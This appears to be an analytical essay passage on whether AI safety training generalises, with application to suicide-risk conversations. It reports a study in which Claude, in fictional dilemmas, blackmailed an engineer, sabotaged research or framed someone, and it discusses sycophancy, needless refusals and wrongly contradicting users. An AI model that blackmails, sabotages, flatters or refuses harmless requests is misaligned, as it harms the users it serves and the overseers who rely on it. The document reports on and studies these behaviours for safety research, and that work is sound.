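A model can also follow a rule in the situations it trained on and fail to apply it elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They measured how often Claude, in fictional dilemmas unrelated to suicide, pursued a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

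Training on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant's behaviour was equally good in both sets of examples, so the explanations seem to have caused most of the improvement.

A smaller dataset did as well with about a tenth as much text, although it looked different from the test. It consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives a considered answer in line with the constitution. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. The model trained on advice also did better on a broad audit of its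 behaviour, while training directly on the dilemmas improved scores on similar dilemmas but not general behaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues also intervened before the model became an assistant, by continuing the base model's training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI characters who behave admirably. Some of these characters set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. They argue that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining wherever safety training has left a gap, so improving what it learns there improves its behaviour in situations nobody anticipated.

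The same explanation could apply to suicide. If safety training covers open requests for instructions but not practical tasks from someone in despair, the model may default to completing the task. Training on advice that explains *why* a good friend would ask a question first might then generalize better than training on more examples of refusal. Nobody has published a test of this. Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the training had not fully worked, since the model gave different answers when asked about "Claude's" beliefs and about its own.

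Another assessment from the same company is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments also found this for direct training on dilemmas, but Lindsey was writing seven months later, after Anthropic had applied the better methods to several generations of Claude. So a good result on blackmail, or even on relationship advice, is weak evidence of how a model will behave with a suicidal user until someone tests that directly.

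### Results for recent models

Anthropic's most detailed figures on how its models respond to suicide risk are for the Claude 4.5 models, from late 2025. Without a system prompt, these models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had the models continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, some of which older versions of Claude had handled badly. Opus 4.1 replied appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%.

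These near-perfect scores differ sharply from the RAND results, where the slightly newer Sonnet 4.6 directly answered 48.2% of the very-high-risk questions, also without a system prompt. Anthropic's examples of clear risk include users in crisis who ask about methods, whereas the RAND questions that Claude answered were short factual requests with no information about the person asking. Both results can be correct if the tests used different kinds of requests.

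Training a new model can also undo earlier progress. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had regressed in some ways when responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Changes to the Claude website's system prompt largely fixed these problems, but they don't apply to products that other companies build on the model. The July card for Opus 5 confirms that the website's prompt makes replies to harmful requests safer than they are through the bare developer interface. Anthropic also found that the model's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. In September, Anthropic described the safeguard and well-being results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with those for Mythos 5.

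OpenAI reported a clearer improvement that month. GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI says the gains extend to serious cases in which the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Earlier models did worst in those cases, so this is the most encouraging claim in the recent cards, but it covers many kinds of harm, not just suicide.

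The two companies' scores can't be used to rank their models, because each company grades its own hard cases by its own standard. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes its hardest tests as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. These tests are closer to a worst case than to normal use. Outside tests help, though few exist for each new model. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis or self-harm, Claude offered crisis resources and held firm even if they objected or tried to change the subject.

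### Needless refusals and coldness

A long-standing worry about safety training is that it makes models refuse harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests, the Claude 4.5 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide, such as questions about prevention research. Safe-completion training also made replies more helpful without making them less safe. But these tests use requests that graders can easily classify as harmless. It is harder to measure how often models wrongly refuse ambiguous messages, such as those a novelist or a bereaved parent might send. An app can also block help that its model would give, as Grok's did in the RAND tests.

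A more persistent problem is that models trained to push back can seem cold. Anthropic had its models continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and counted how often they changed course. Haiku 4.5 did so in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. The remaining 63% to 90% were not all failures, because the set was not limited to conversations that needed correcting. Anthropic attributes the differences between models largely to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, but testing showed that users could find this excessive, and it deliberately reduced the tendency in Opus.

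Opus 4.5 still did very well when another model was set up to elicit sycophancy over dozens of exchanges. All three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. So a model can avoid becoming sycophantic and still have trouble stopping once a conversation is already sycophantic. Someone whose conversation has drifted for weeks needs a model that can also stop.

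### Contradicting users who are right

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist correct objections. Suppose users are right in 60% of their disputes with a chatbot. The chatbot gives way to 90% of correct objections and 50% of mistaken ones, so it ends up wrong in 26% of disputes. If training lowers both rates by 30 percentage points, it ends up wrong in 32%. A sycophancy test in which every user is mistaken would still show a large improvement, because the chatbot would give way 20% of the time instead of 50%.

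Developers can avoid this by training and testing models on conversations in which the user is right as well as ones in which the user is wrong. Vennemeyer's steering experiments suggest that models can learn to distinguish true claims from false ones, since reducing agreement with false claims hardly affected agreement with true ones, but the claims were sums and simple facts. Anthropic's classifier for personal guidance checks whether Claude is willing to push back and maintain its position when challenged. If the conversation includes only one spouse's account of a marriage, neither Claude nor the classifier can determine whether the user's objection is correct. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived has the same problem.

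In a conversation about suicide, needless contradiction can do harm. A person who says their doctor dismissed them or their family makes things worse may be right, and a model that treats every bleak statement as distorted thinking repeats the experience of not being believed. A good reply can accept that someone failed to help them and still question the conclusion that nobody ever will.

### When users prefer the flattering model

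A company may lose some users even when it corrects the tendency with good judgement, as the backlash against GPT-5 showed. In the *Science* experiments, people discussing their own conflicts rated the sycophantic chatbot more highly. The safe-completion study seems to suggest otherwise, because its human reviewers clearly favoured the safe-completion models when asked which reply best balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm, but they were judging replies to other people's requests.

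A company that tests a less sycophantic model on its users should therefore expect some loss of approval and decide beforehand how much it will accept. Otherwise it may respond to complaints by training the model to push back less. The loss can vary by subject, because a developer can insist on firmness where a life may be at risk and defer more to users' preferences elsewhere. Opus 4.5 shows something like this pattern. Anthropic had made it less inclined to push back in general, but it recovered better than Sonnet 4.5 when it took over conversations about suicide and self-harm.
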